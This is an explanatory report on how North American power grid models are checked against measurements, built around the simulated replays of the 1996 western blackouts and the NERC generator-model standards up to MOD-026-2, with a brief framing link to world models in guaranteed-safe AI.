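# Validating power grid models against measured behaviour, and what the record means for guaranteed-safe AI

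## What grid models are for and what checking them involves

A power grid model is a computer simulation of generators, transmission lines and customers' equipment. Engineers use these models to decide how much power a line may carry and to predict which equipment failures the grid will survive, because they cannot test most of those failures on the real system. Model validation means comparing a model's predictions with measurements from the grid. It became regular practice in North America after simulations failed to reproduce the 1996 blackouts in the west of the continent, and parts of it are now mandatory.

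A similar need arises in guaranteed-safe AI, where researchers want to prove that an AI system will stay within safe bounds. The proof would depend on a mathematical "world model" of how the system's actions affect the world, and would be only as reliable as that model. It therefore matters whether grid engineers' methods could show that a world model is accurate enough to rely on.

### The grid as one machine

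An interconnection is a large area whose generators all run in step at one frequency. North America has four (the Eastern, the Western, Québec, and most of Texas), and only a few direct-current ties join them. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid, describes each interconnection as "essentially one large machine". When a large generator in Kentucky suddenly stops, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto.

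Grids still store little electricity, so generators must produce power at the moment customers use it. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows how closely supply matches demand. The North American target is 60 hertz. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. The inertia of these heavy machines slows the change, giving governors, the controls that raise or lower a generator's mechanical power when frequency moves, a little time to respond. If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system.

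Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through lines and appliances. It varies from place to place and depends heavily on reactive power. Real power does useful work, such as turning a pump, while reactive power maintains the electric and magnetic fields that motors, transformers and lines need to operate. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so generators and devices such as capacitor banks have to supply it close to where it is needed. A shortage lowers voltage. A mild shortage can dim the lights when a large motor starts, and a severe one can end in voltage collapse. At a conventional power station, the excitation system controls how much reactive power the generator delivers by setting the current in its field winding.

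A disturbance also sets groups of generators swinging against one another, and power surges back and forth along the lines between them. Damping is the rate at which such an oscillation dies away. In the simplest case, a swing that starts at size A has size A·e^(−σt) after t seconds. The oscillation fades if σ is positive and grows if σ is negative, and it can keep growing until equipment disconnects or the interconnection breaks into pieces.

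### What each kind of model can show

A power flow model represents the grid at one steady moment. Engineers enter the electrical properties of each line, the output and voltage setting of each generator and the load at each substation, and the program calculates the voltages and flows consistent with these inputs. The base case is the shared data set that describes a whole region for a chosen season and load level. An engineer can remove a line from the base case and solve again to see which other lines would overload and where voltage would be too low if the grid settled into a new steady state, but the model cannot show whether it would settle.

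A dynamic model starts from the power flow solution and follows the equipment forward in time by solving differential equations. *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a white paper by a task force of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, puts the time constants that matter between a few tens of milliseconds and many seconds. Governors, excitation systems and motors all act within that range. If the simulation starts from the wrong flows, it can fail to reproduce a recorded event even when every machine is modelled correctly.

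The dynamic models that planners have used for decades are mostly positive-sequence models. These are also called "RMS", "phasor domain" or "transient stability" models, according to ESIG's *EMT Training Combined Presentation Files* (2025), slides from an industry training course. A grid carries power in three phases, which are alternating waves each a third of a cycle apart. As long as the three are balanced, one magnitude and one angle describe them all, and the simulation program can leave out the shape of the wave. This simplification makes it practical to simulate an entire interconnection.

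Positive-sequence models, which represent neither the separate phases nor the wave, lose little accuracy on the slow swings of heavy rotating machines. They are less suited to inverter-based resources, which are solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics. Software largely determines how these plants respond, and an inverter can shut itself off within a single cycle, a sixtieth of a second, because of what happens on one phase alone. A positive-sequence model cannot faithfully represent such a trip, yet most faults affect the phases unequally, according to NERC's *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling for BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resources* (2023). NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025), written by the engineers who drafted the current rules on plant models, adds that generic positive-sequence models often fail to show when a plant's controls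 are unstable or disturb those of a neighbouring plant. These models can also run into numerical problems where the surrounding grid is electrically weak.

Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models fill this gap. They compute the voltage and current waves themselves, phase by phase, in time steps far shorter than a cycle, and can include the control code that runs in the real inverter. Engineers developed the technique in the late 1960s for problems such as lightning protection. It requires more computing power, specialist staff and detailed data that often only the manufacturer has. NERC therefore advised planners to screen for cases that need an EMT study, while planners continue to use positive-sequence models to study whole regions.

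A more detailed model is not always a better one. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, cautions that a positive-sequence model is not necessarily bad, and that having an EMT model does not prove that the model is good. A model's quality depends a lot on its parameters, the numbers that fit a general model to one particular plant. An EMT model with the wrong trip settings will compute the wrong behaviour despite its detail.

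### How a simulated failure becomes an operating limit

Electricity spreads over every available path from generators to customers, and operators cannot steer it as a valve steers water. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines almost at once. Operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose its most important generator or line at any moment without pushing the remaining equipment past its emergency ratings or stability limits. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one.

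Some of the limits come from heat. A line that carries too much current stretches and sags, perhaps into a tree, and engineers can work out its rating without simulating the rest of the grid. Stability limits depend on how the whole system would respond to a failure, so engineers need dynamic models to set them. They start with a base case in which a given amount of power crosses a group of lines, then simulate a contingency, such as the sudden loss of a generator. If voltages recover, the generators stay in step and the swings die away, the engineers raise the transfer and try again. They repeat this for each serious contingency. The highest transfer that passes every test, usually less a margin, becomes the limit that operators enforce.

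Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model shows a path surviving its worst contingency at 4,000 megawatts, but the real grid would survive it only at 3,500. Operators who hold the flow at 3,900 believe they are safe, and usually learn otherwise only when the contingency happens. Now suppose the real grid could survive at 4,500. The same limit leaves 500 megawatts of capacity idle whenever demand for it is high, and customers may end up paying for a new line that nobody needed. NERC's task force said that optimistic models can lead to unsafe operation and under-investment, and pessimistic ones to waste. The pessimistic error is less dangerous but may well last longer, since a line that never runs near its true limit gives no one a reason to question the modelled one. Capacity can also go unused when engineers stop trusting a model. After the 1996 blackouts, western operators cut the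 limit on the California-Oregon Intertie from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts.

Planners run the same kind of study for grids that do not exist yet, sometimes many years ahead. Nobody can directly check those models against measurements, so NERC's task force could ask only that the parts representing today's equipment match a validated model of today's grid.

### Who supplies the models and who reviews them

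In the United States, NERC develops and enforces the mandatory reliability standards. FERC must approve each standard before it takes effect. FERC can order NERC to address a problem and can enforce the standards itself, but Congress did not give it the power to write them.

Several organisations handle the models. A generator owner supplies a dynamic model of its plant, with parameters and documentation, to a transmission planner. The transmission planner studies how the plant would affect the grid and either accepts the model or sends it back with reasons. A planning coordinator, which covers a wider area, agrees with its transmission planners on what data everyone must submit, and compares the model of its own part of the system with recorded behaviour. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) gives estimates of 1,834 generator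 owners, 208 transmission planners and 62 planning coordinators. So the engineers who run a regional study depend on models of plants that other companies own, most of which the engineers have probably never seen.

The owners do not always know their plants well either. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, reports in *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* that many owners of inverter-based plants had no access to their own model data. They relied on consultants or manufacturers even for basic facts such as control settings.

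### Verification, validation and calibration

Engineers long used "verification" and "validation" loosely when they talked about checking models. In February 2026 FERC approved definitions of both terms that NERC had proposed. Model verification means "confirming that model structure and parameter values are representative of" the equipment's design and settings, by reviewing documentation. Model validation means "comparing simulation results with measurements" to judge how closely the model matches what instruments recorded. Older documents can use the terms differently. As recently as 2023, NERC used "verification" for checking that a model meets performance and quality requirements, and "validation" for making sure that it represents the actual equipment.

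The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows why the difference matters. On June 14, 2004, several protective relays failed, a fault stayed on the grid for more than 30 seconds, and three of the plant's generating units tripped. A simulation of the event reproduced the frequency and the flows on major lines reasonably well. But while voltage was low, the simulated Palo Verde generators put out nearly 50 percent more reactive power than the real ones had. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, found the same bias at almost all large hydroelectric plants.

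NERC's task force attributed the discrepancy to how simulation programs treated saturation, the effect in which each further increase in field current adds less to the magnetic field in a generator's iron core. The fault was in the programs' equations, so an engineer could have copied every number correctly from the plant's documents and still had a model that behaved wrongly. The error was also in the dangerous direction, because reactive power holds voltage up at such a moment.

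But a recording cannot replace the document review. If a plant is set to disconnect at a certain voltage and the disturbance never pushed voltage that low, the measurements don't show that setting. The review depends on owners reporting settings honestly and keeping their paperwork current. Texas RE found frequent mismatches between the values owners had reported and those actually used in the plant, including the settings for ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance.

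Calibration, a third activity, means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits the measurements. *Model Validation Using Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (Silverstein, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers combine it with validation. They feed a disturbance recorded by phasor measurement units (PMUs) into the model and compare the simulated response with the measured one. PMUs typically record voltage and current at least 30 times a second with a shared time stamp. If the difference is within preset bounds, the engineers accept the model. Otherwise they calibrate it or revise its structure, and a revised model has to go through validation again. Silverstein and colleagues report that, in Bonneville's experience, 60 to 70 percent of the plant models that generator owners had developed did not accurately predict how the plants behaved in actual disturbances.

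Calibration can also hide an error. Someone could have adjusted the Palo Verde parameters until the simulated reactive power matched the June 2004 recording, without correcting the error in how the model treated saturation. Partly for this reason, NERC's task force advised engineers to look for the best match across several system conditions rather than fit a single response.

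## Replaying the August 1996 western blackout in simulation

The western grid of North America broke apart twice in the summer of 1996, on July 2 and August 10. After each outage, engineers simulated the recorded sequence of failures using the planners' existing models, and each time the simulated grid survived. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes what was wrong with the August simulation and what the three engineers changed to make it fail as the real grid had. All three worked at Bonneville, and the trouble had begun on its network. The WSCC, or Western Systems Coordinating Council, was a voluntary body through which the region's utilities set reliability criteria and shared model data.

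### From a sagging line to four islands

August 10 was a hot Saturday, and the rivers of the Northwest were unusually full for the time of year. Hydroelectric power was flowing from British Columbia through Washington and Oregon to California. It went south on the California-Oregon Intertie, which consists of three 500-kilovolt lines, and the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Celilo to Sylmar, near Los Angeles. Near the northern end of both interties, the dam at The Dalles was running only five of its 22 generators because it had to spill water to protect young salmon. With fewer generators running, there was less reactive power to hold up the voltage.

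*Bonneville/Western U.S. Power Outage* (1997), the record of a hearing by the House Committee on Resources, reprints the WSCC's official account of the blackout. During the early afternoon, three 500-kilovolt lines around Portland went out of service, two of them after arcing to trees. At 15:42:37 a fourth, the Keeler-Allston line, sagged too close to a tree and flashed over. The 1,300 megawatts it had been carrying shifted to lines east of the Cascade Mountains and to lower-voltage lines near Portland, some of which now carried up to 115 percent of their thermal rating. Voltage fell along the lower Columbia River. The generators at McNary dam raised their reactive power output to the most they could sustain and held it there for nearly five minutes.

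At 15:47:36 one of the overloaded lines sagged into another tree. A second later the McNary generators began to trip, because relays in their excitation systems malfunctioned at high field voltage. Within about a minute and a half all thirteen running units had tripped. Power began to surge back and forth between the north and the south of the grid, about once every four seconds. The surges stayed the same size at first, then grew until the power on the intertie was swinging by about 1,000 megawatts. At 15:48:52 protective relays opened the intertie's lines.

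Power that had been flowing to California now surged east and south through Idaho, Utah, Colorado and Arizona, and more lines tripped along the way. The grid split into four islands. Kosterev and colleagues put the loss at 30,390 megawatts of load and 7.49 million customers, some of whom waited about nine hours for their power to return. (The WSCC's own total is 30,489 megawatts.)

### Four criteria for a match

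Kosterev and colleagues first built a power flow that matched the operators' telemetry from just before the tree contact at 15:47:36. They then applied the recorded trips in one of EPRI's simulation programs and compared the result with recordings from around the region. Because the trips were inputs, the model only had to compute how the grid would respond to them, and the replay could not show whether anyone would have foreseen a relay fault that removed thirteen generators. The replay also ended with the loss of the intertie, so it left out the cascade that followed.

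The engineers judged the simulation by four criteria:

1. The frequency and damping of the north-south oscillation, and how both changed as the disturbance went on.
2. The change in the DC line from steady power to oscillating power.
3. The average course of voltages, line flows and system frequency.
4. The timing of the swings at different places relative to one another: on the intertie, on the DC line, at the Grand Coulee dam and on the ties to British Columbia.

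They wanted to capture "the mechanism and driving forces" of the instability because they needed to understand these to work out which reinforcements would prevent another one. Matching a single curve would not have been enough, since an engineer can make the simulated voltage at one substation oscillate and grow in many ways, such as by weakening the damping of generators that had nothing to do with the event. Such a model would probably fail the other tests. In the recordings, damping worsened in steps as the grid changed, so the simulation had to worsen at the same points. The simulated DC line had to change its behaviour without anyone scripting the change. The fourth criterion checked which parts of the grid swung together and which swung against each other, a pattern that depends on where the machines are and how strongly the lines connect them.

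None of the criteria had a numerical tolerance. Kosterev and colleagues gave figures for frequency and damping but otherwise compared the curves by eye, and they reported "very good agreement".

### What the standard database got wrong

The first replay used the standard WSCC database, which the council had assembled from each utility's data. The simulated oscillations died away quickly, voltage did not decay, the DC line kept delivering constant power, and frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as on the real grid. A planner who had studied this sequence in advance with this database would have found nothing to worry about. Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation behaved like the recordings.

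The simulated frequency dip was too shallow because of how the database modelled steam plants. Their governors responded to the loss of McNary by raising power at once. Many real plants could not do this, because in some operating modes a large boiler takes minutes to respond to a fall in frequency. In the simulation, the engineers blocked the governors of large steam turbines throughout the region, but not those of hydroelectric plants. The simulated dip then agreed very closely with the recorded one. This was a crude fix because it applied one assumption to many different plants, and engineers later developed better governor models.

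Another change was to add automatic generation control, a central system that adjusts the output of selected plants until frequency and the power exchanged between areas return to schedule. Dynamic simulations usually leave it out. On August 10 it raised output at Grand Coulee, Chief Joseph and John Day. Most of the replacement power came from the upper Columbia, so it travelled farther to California than McNary's power had, over lines that were already under stress. With this action included, the simulated flow on the intertie rose after the first trips, as the actual flow had.

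The missing voltage decay had several causes, all at plants along the lower Columbia. The database gave these plants more freedom to support voltage than they really had:

- At three Army Corps of Engineers dams, a plant-wide control system had spent the five minutes after the Keeler-Allston loss bringing each generator's reactive power back within its normal limits.
- McNary had limiters that capped its field current.
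- Two newer gas-fired plants, Hermiston and Coyote Springs, were holding a fixed ratio of real to reactive power, so they gave little help when voltage fell.
- At the Boardman coal plant an operator had turned the reactive power down by hand.

With these controls in the model, simulated voltages in the area matched the recorded ones. People at the plants had chosen some of the settings for their own reasons, and those settings would not have appeared in any document describing the generator.

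The DC line needed a new model because the database represented it as a simple link with one converter at each end. Each end actually had two sets of converters with different controls, an older set that still included mercury-arc valves and a newer one built from thyristors. As the alternating voltage at Celilo sagged, the older converters reached the limit of their range at the low point of every swing, lost control of the current, and regained it at the high point. A control function then tried to keep power constant by transferring control of the current to the Sylmar end, which made the power swings larger. Bonneville's detailed model reproduced this transfer and the behaviour of the separate converters.

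After these four changes, the simulated grid still had more damping than the real one. The last change was to the loads in the Northwest and Canada, which the database modelled as constant-current loads, whose power falls in proportion to voltage. Kosterev and colleagues replaced them with a mixture of induction motors and simpler loads, reasoning that air conditioners and irrigation pumps must have made up much of the demand on such a hot day. That is plausible, but nobody had measured the mixture, whereas the other four changes mostly concerned equipment and controls that an engineer could inspect. The final agreement on damping, the property that decided whether the grid held together, depended on the part of the model that the engineers knew least about. Load models remained a problem long afterwards.

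### How close the repaired model came

Kosterev and colleagues estimated frequency and damping with Prony analysis, which represents a recording as a sum of waves that grow or decay. The table gives their results for the voltage at Malin, a substation on the intertie near the California border.

| Stage | Recorded | Simulated with the standard database | Simulated after the five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
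| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, about 0% | Well damped | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic generation control raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | Well damped | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | Well damped | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur, engineers at Powertech Labs in British Columbia, put the damping for the standard database at 8.1 percent in a discussion printed with the paper by Kosterev and colleagues. The paper itself gives no damping figure for that database.

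If these percentages are damping ratios, as is the usual convention, a swing of frequency f and damping ratio ζ decays at a rate σ of approximately 2πfζ. For the last recorded stage, σ = 2π × 0.217 × (−0.0762), or about −0.104 per second. The negative rate means the swings were growing, with a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.104, or about 6.7 seconds. Each full swing took 4.6 seconds, so the surges doubled roughly every one and a half swings, and operators had no time to intervene.

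The same calculation for the repaired model gives a doubling time of 8.4 seconds. Over the final twelve seconds that the engineers analysed, the real swings would have grown by a factor of about 3.5 and the simulated ones by 2.7. The repaired model therefore still slightly underestimated the growth, but the simulation using the standard database had shown no growth at all.

The recorded damping figures are estimates. Hauer and Dagle's *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (1999), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives −6.3 percent at 0.216 hertz for the end of the same oscillation, almost exactly the damping that the repaired model produced. For the start it gives −3.1 percent, where Kosterev and colleagues found roughly zero. The two analyses differ from each other at least as much as the repaired model still differs from the measurements. Damping was changing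 from one swing to the next, so an estimate depends on which seconds of the recording the analyst chooses.

A second group, Venkatasubramanian and Li at Washington State University, made similar changes and obtained a similar match in *Analysis of 1996 Western American Electric Blackouts*. Bonneville gave them its DC line models, and they tuned part of the load model until the initial damping agreed with the recordings, so this was not a fully separate check. At Tacoma, the simulated frequency still fell only to about 59.94 hertz, less than half the recorded dip to about 59.87, even though they too had blocked the steam governors. The real voltages also collapsed faster than the simulated ones in the last stage.

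Both groups' simulations matched the same event they had used to find the errors. Kosterev and colleagues kept changing the model until it reproduced the August 10 blackout, so the match shows that their explanation can account for that day. It is much weaker evidence that the model would predict a different failure, as with any model fitted after the event.

### Another model that also fitted

The Powertech engineers had already reproduced the growing oscillations without any motor loads. They assumed instead that more of the demand was constant-power load, which draws more current as voltage falls. In their model, the new load assumptions and automatic generation control together reduced damping from 8.1 percent to −3.2 percent. They concluded that the grid had lost its ability to damp a well-known oscillation once the lines near Portland had tripped and the McNary units began to trip.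 They thought the DC line and the generation control had affected the swings but had not been the fundamental cause.

The disagreement mattered because each account implied a different remedy. Power system stabilizers damp oscillations by varying a generator's excitation, and Powertech's simulations showed that adjusting them at just three plants in southern California would have eliminated the growing swings. Kosterev and colleagues thought the grid was short of reactive power and stretched over too long a path. Their simulations showed that extra capacitors in Oregon and Washington would have prevented the outage, and that the grid would have stayed stable if the McNary units had not tripped.

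Kosterev and colleagues objected that Powertech had picked its loads to produce negative damping, without regard to what customers were running. They also pointed out that Powertech had to raise a limit in its simplified DC model from 5 to 9 degrees to come near the recorded behaviour, a change with no physical basis. These are good reasons to prefer the Bonneville model, but they are arguments about physical realism, and the recordings alone had not settled the choice between the models.

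The evidence about the DC line is weaker than the close match suggests. Hauer and Dagle noted that Bonneville's recorder could delay one channel by as much as half a second relative to another. At 0.23 hertz, that is about 41 degrees of a cycle, which in the worst case would produce phase differences close to those Kosterev and colleagues had used in their analysis. The fourth criterion depends on this kind of comparison. Earlier WSCC studies had also found that the line's standard controls made little difference to damping, although none had simulated a disturbance quite like this one. Hauer and Dagle regarded the line's role as an open question.

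Venkatasubramanian and Li's results partly support both accounts. In their model, losing the lines near Portland was enough to push damping to −0.1 percent before any McNary unit tripped. This supports Powertech's account of how the instability began, but it does not explain how fast the system broke up. With every McNary unit gone but no action by automatic generation control, damping was only −0.4 percent, so a swing would take nearly two minutes to double. Operators might have had time to cut the flow to California. When the researchers included the generation control, damping fell to −1.6 percent and the doubling time to about half a minute, and larger swings grew faster still. The generation control seems to have made a slowly growing instability grow quickly, as Kosterev and colleagues had argued, though all these figures come from a model with tuned loads.

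### The July outage

The July 2 blackout was a different kind of failure, a voltage collapse. At 14:24 a line from the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming arced to a tree and tripped, and a faulty relay disconnected a parallel line. An automatic scheme shut down two of the plant's four generators, as designed for the loss of both lines, but voltage around Boise, Idaho, still began to sag. Over about the next twenty seconds, several small generators dropped out, and then a relay opened a line from Montana. Boise's voltage fell from about 210 to 150 kilovolts in three seconds, the collapse spread to the California-Oregon Intertie, and the grid broke into five islands. About two million customers lost power.

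When Venkatasubramanian and Li replayed this sequence with the standard data, after correcting a few faulty generator entries, Boise's voltage recovered. They traced the recovery to reactive power from the nearby Brownlee generators and a synchronous condenser (a spinning machine that supplies reactive power but no real power). In the simulation, both kept carrying field currents that the real machines could not have sustained. The researchers added the limiters that protect such machines from overheating, using settings supplied by Idaho Power. They also represented 40 percent of Idaho's load as induction motors, tuned the load at Boise to match the recorded voltage, and blocked the governors of large thermal plants. With these changes, the simulated voltage collapsed at the same time as the real one.

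In the new model, power on the intertie still swung more widely than in the recordings, and the swings died away somewhat faster. Even so, the July and August replays showed the same faults in the standard data, which allowed generators to support voltage beyond their real limits, made steam plants respond too readily, and left out motors. These were general weaknesses in the database, and they all made the grid look stronger than it was.

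The July model also represented the failure more precisely than a steady-state power flow could. In the power flow, losing the two Bridger lines was enough to collapse the grid, because no solution existed without added reactive power near Boise. In the dynamic simulation, the grid survived that loss at low voltage until three small generators with a combined output of 80 megawatts also tripped. The power flow was more pessimistic because it assumed that customers would keep drawing full power however low the voltage went.

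In simulation, Boise's voltage stabilised if relays cut off a tenth of the city's load after two seconds of low voltage, but a five-second delay was too long. The next day, the same line arced again, apparently to the same tree, and the same relay misfired. Operators disconnected 600 megawatts of load around Boise and the grid held, which roughly confirmed that shedding load could work.

### Limits that rested on the old models

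After the July 2 outage, four utilities calculated new limits for the California-Oregon Intertie. The limit in force on the afternoon of August 10 was 4,740 megawatts, and the actual flow was about 4,350, almost 400 megawatts below it.

Venkatasubramanian and Li used their August model to estimate the power flow at which the grid would become unstable. The oscillation would have lost all its damping at about 4,860 megawatts with the Keeler-Allston line in service, at 4,570 after that line tripped, and at 4,385 after the next failures near Portland. The last figure was slightly below the flow in their model. So for the five minutes before the McNary units began to trip, the official limit was higher than the flow at which swings would start to grow by themselves. The grid also no longer met the N-1 criterion, because in the same model the loss of a single line on the intertie would have set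 off growing oscillations.

Poor models were only part of the reason. The WSCC report reprinted by the House Committee on Resources found that nobody had studied what losing Keeler-Allston would do under those conditions. It also found that Bonneville was unknowingly breaking the council's reliability criteria before the line tripped. Three McNary units had also tripped in the July outage before the intertie opened. Engineers had not yet analysed those trips when they set the new limits, so the studies assumed McNary would stay connected.

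Much of this had been known for years. John Hauer, who took part in the WSCC's oscillation work from 1988 to 1994, wrote in another discussion printed with the 1999 paper that his colleagues had already reported all the modelling problems it described except, arguably, the DC line. They had compared models with tests and disturbances and found that planners underestimated the risk of slow swings between Canada and California. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the WSCC had approved its working groups' recommendations but not carried them out. Hauer and Dagle blamed the loss of people who remembered the problem and cuts in engineering staff as utilities prepared for a competitive market.

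In the summer of 1997 utilities had to reduce permitted transfers by 150 megawatts because the region's standard simulation program still lacked an adequate model of the DC line. After the blackout, the WSCC also began testing power plants across the region so that planners would no longer have to rely on unverified data from the owners.

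## Who must check which generator model

The WSCC's test programme covered only the western grid, and the council was a voluntary body with no authority over utilities elsewhere. In 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, Congress added a section to the Federal Power Act that made reliability standards legally enforceable. The following year, FERC certified NERC as the organisation that writes them.

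In Order 693, issued in March 2007, FERC approved the first 83 mandatory standards. These required owners to hand over data about their generators, but not to test whether the data were right. NERC had also submitted two standards on testing what generators can produce. FERC neither approved nor rejected them, because they left the procedures to regional organisations and NERC had not filed those procedures. FERC's *Generator Verification Reliability Standards* (2014), also called Order 796, closed the gap in March 2014 by approving MOD-025-2, MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1, more than seventeen years after the August 1996 blackout.

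### The three standards of 2014

The three NERC standards correspond roughly to errors engineers found when they replayed the 1996 blackouts. *Standard MOD-025-2* requires owners to establish how much real and reactive power their machines can deliver. *Reliability Standard MOD-026-1* dealt with the model of the excitation system, including any power system stabilizer, and with plant-wide voltage controls. *Standard MOD-027-1* dealt with governors and other controls that adjust real power when frequency changes.

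The size thresholds are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit for a machine's total rating, real and reactive power together.

| Standard | What the owner checks | Size threshold | Repeat interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-025-2 | Real and reactive power capability | Units above 20 MVA; plants above 75 MVA | Five years, and never more than 66 months |
| MOD-026-1 | Model of excitation and plant voltage controls | Eastern and Québec: units or plants above 100 MVA. Western: above 75 MVA. Texas: units above 50 MVA, plants above 75 MVA | Ten years |
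| MOD-027-1 | Model of governor and frequency controls | Same as MOD-026-1 | Ten years |

Under MOD-025-2, an owner must also repeat the check within a year of discovering that capability has changed by more than 10 percent. Under MOD-026-1, NERC let a planner extend the requirements to a smaller unit if there was a technical justification.

According to Texas RE's *NSRF MOD-026-1* (2024), the owner had to submit a type of model that the transmission planner accepted. The planner then had 90 days to report whether the model was usable, and the owner had 90 days to answer any questions. A usable model had to start without errors, stay nearly still when nothing disturbed it, and settle after a disturbance in an otherwise stable simulation, but it could meet these criteria without describing the plant accurately.

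A NERC group requested a revision of MOD-025-2 because, according to NERC, the required tests take a lot of time and expertise but have rarely produced data suitable for planning models, which was their stated purpose. One likely reason is that an operator can seldom push a generator to its reactive limit without driving the local voltage outside its allowed range, so the test ends early and records a value well below the generator's true capability.

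NERC appointed a team to work on the request in July 2021, but the project's main product has been a different standard. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) lists the project as "System Model Validation with IBRs", meaning the comparison of regional models with recorded behaviour. MOD-025-2 still appears to be in force. FERC's 2026 order retired MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1 but not MOD-025-2, and MRO, the regional reliability body for the north-central part of the continent, has a guide to MOD-025-2 dated June 2026.

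### Inverter plants and Order 901

The 2014 standards suited spinning machines better than power electronics. According to NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), a NERC task force reviewed the standards in March 2020 and found that their methods left most of an inverter-based resource's parameters unverified. A modest voltage or frequency test exercises only a few of the many settings in a modern inverter plant.

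The submissions in Texas support this. Besides the mismatched settings described earlier, Texas RE found that 20 percent of facilities had artificially capped their reactive power at a power factor of 0.95. Power factor is the ratio of real power to total power, so at full output such a plant supplies reactive power equal to at most a third of its real power, even if its inverters could supply more.

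In October 2023, after disturbances in which inverter-based plants had cut their output or tripped, FERC issued Order 901, directing NERC to write new rules on data sharing, model validation, planning and operating studies, and plant performance. According to FERC's later summary, the rules on models would require owners of inverter-based plants to install disturbance recorders and share the recordings, and planners to validate the plant models against those recordings. FERC also wanted a uniform process for verifying models, with the same minimum requirements for inverter-based and conventional plants.

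NERC had been trying to replace MOD-026-1 since 2020. NERC's *Verifications of Models and Data for Generators* (2025), slides from a March 2025 workshop, counts three drafts from before Order 901. The order set a deadline of November 4, 2025, but NERC's rules require the industry to approve a standard before its board can adopt it. In the first ballot of 2025, approval was only 34.47 percent, according to slides for a NERC webinar that August. Many commenters were worried about older plants whose manufacturers no longer existed or no longer helped.

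By late October approval had risen to 83.3 percent, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025), a paper by Ontario's grid operator, IESO. NERC's board adopted MOD-026-2 on October 31, four days before the deadline, and FERC approved it in February 2026.

### What an owner must submit

MOD-026-2 merges the excitation and governor standards and extends them to inverter-based plants, high-voltage direct-current lines and the larger devices that support voltage on the transmission network. The August 2025 draft, NERC's *MOD-026-2* (2025), has seven requirements, R1 to R7. Some details changed over two more ballots, but FERC's order describes the owners' main duties in the same terms.

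The new standard covers smaller plants than MOD-026-1 did. It applies to inverter-based plants from 20 MVA if they connect at 60 kilovolts or more. For conventional generators, the draft relies on NERC's general definition of the bulk electric system, which covers single units above 20 MVA and plants above 75 MVA. A stand-alone 60 MVA unit in the Eastern Interconnection now needs a checked model, whereas under MOD-026-1 it needed one only if a planner justified including it.

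R2 applies to every facility that the standard covers. The owner provides a positive-sequence model of the equipment in service, including whichever limiters and protective functions the planner has specified, and supports it with two kinds of evidence:

- **Documents.** The owner shows that the adjustable, site-specific parameters represent the plant's design and settings. If the owner cannot verify a parameter, it must tell the planner in writing which one and why.
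- **Measured response.** The owner compares the model's behaviour with a recording from a staged test or a real disturbance. It needs one event that moves voltage or reactive power, and one that moves frequency or real power.

Without the written statement about unverified parameters, a planner who receives a model with 200 parameters cannot tell which values somebody read from the plant's controls and which are the manufacturer's defaults. The statement does not correct doubtful values, but it shows the planner which ones to treat with caution and vary in a study.

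Under the draft, a frequency disturbance counts only if the deviation is at least 0.04 hertz in the Eastern Interconnection, 0.08 in the Western and Texas interconnections or 0.30 in Québec, and the plant was in a mode that responds to frequency. The minimums differ because losing the same generator moves frequency less in a bigger interconnection. The dip recorded at Tacoma on August 10, 1996, about 0.13 hertz, would have qualified. Disturbances of this size are mild compared with the ones that break up a grid. If a plant responds to a 0.08 hertz dip as its model predicts, that shows the governor model is about right near normal frequency. It doesn't test the plant's trip settings, so the planner relies on the documents for those.

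R3 adds an EMT model for inverter-based plants, direct-current lines and other devices built from power electronics. The model has to cover the whole facility, from the inverters and the cables that connect them to the plant controller and the main transformer, with every enabled protective function that can trip the plant and the functions that limit its output. The owner again supplies documents and a measured comparison, as for the positive-sequence model, and two further comparisons that deal with large disturbances:

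- For an inverter-based plant, the owner compares the EMT model of a single inverter with a test of the real hardware, usually at the factory or in a laboratory. If it cannot obtain test results, it must document the reason.
- The owner runs the positive-sequence and EMT models of the plant through large disturbances that the planner defines, and documents how the responses compare.

Comparing the two models matters because planners will keep using the positive-sequence model for regional studies. If the plant stays connected in that model during a fault that trips it in the EMT model, the regional study may be too optimistic about that plant. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence of accuracy, since both could contain the same wrong setting.

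Under R4, the owner has 180 days to send updated models and evidence after any change that alters the plant's dynamic response, unless the owner and planner agree on another date. This includes changes to hardware, software, firmware, settings and control modes. The duty is probably the most important one for inverter-based plants, where a firmware update can change how hundreds of inverters behave without anyone replacing a part. It depends on the owner recognising that the update changed the response.

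### How planners decide what is acceptable

None of these requirements sets a numerical limit on how far the simulated and measured curves may differ. R2 requires a documented comparison, and under R1 each transmission planner and its planning coordinator write their own rules for judging models. They choose which protective functions a model must include, which EMT software and level of detail they will accept, and any further tests. NERC had them write the rules jointly so that both could use the resulting models in their studies.

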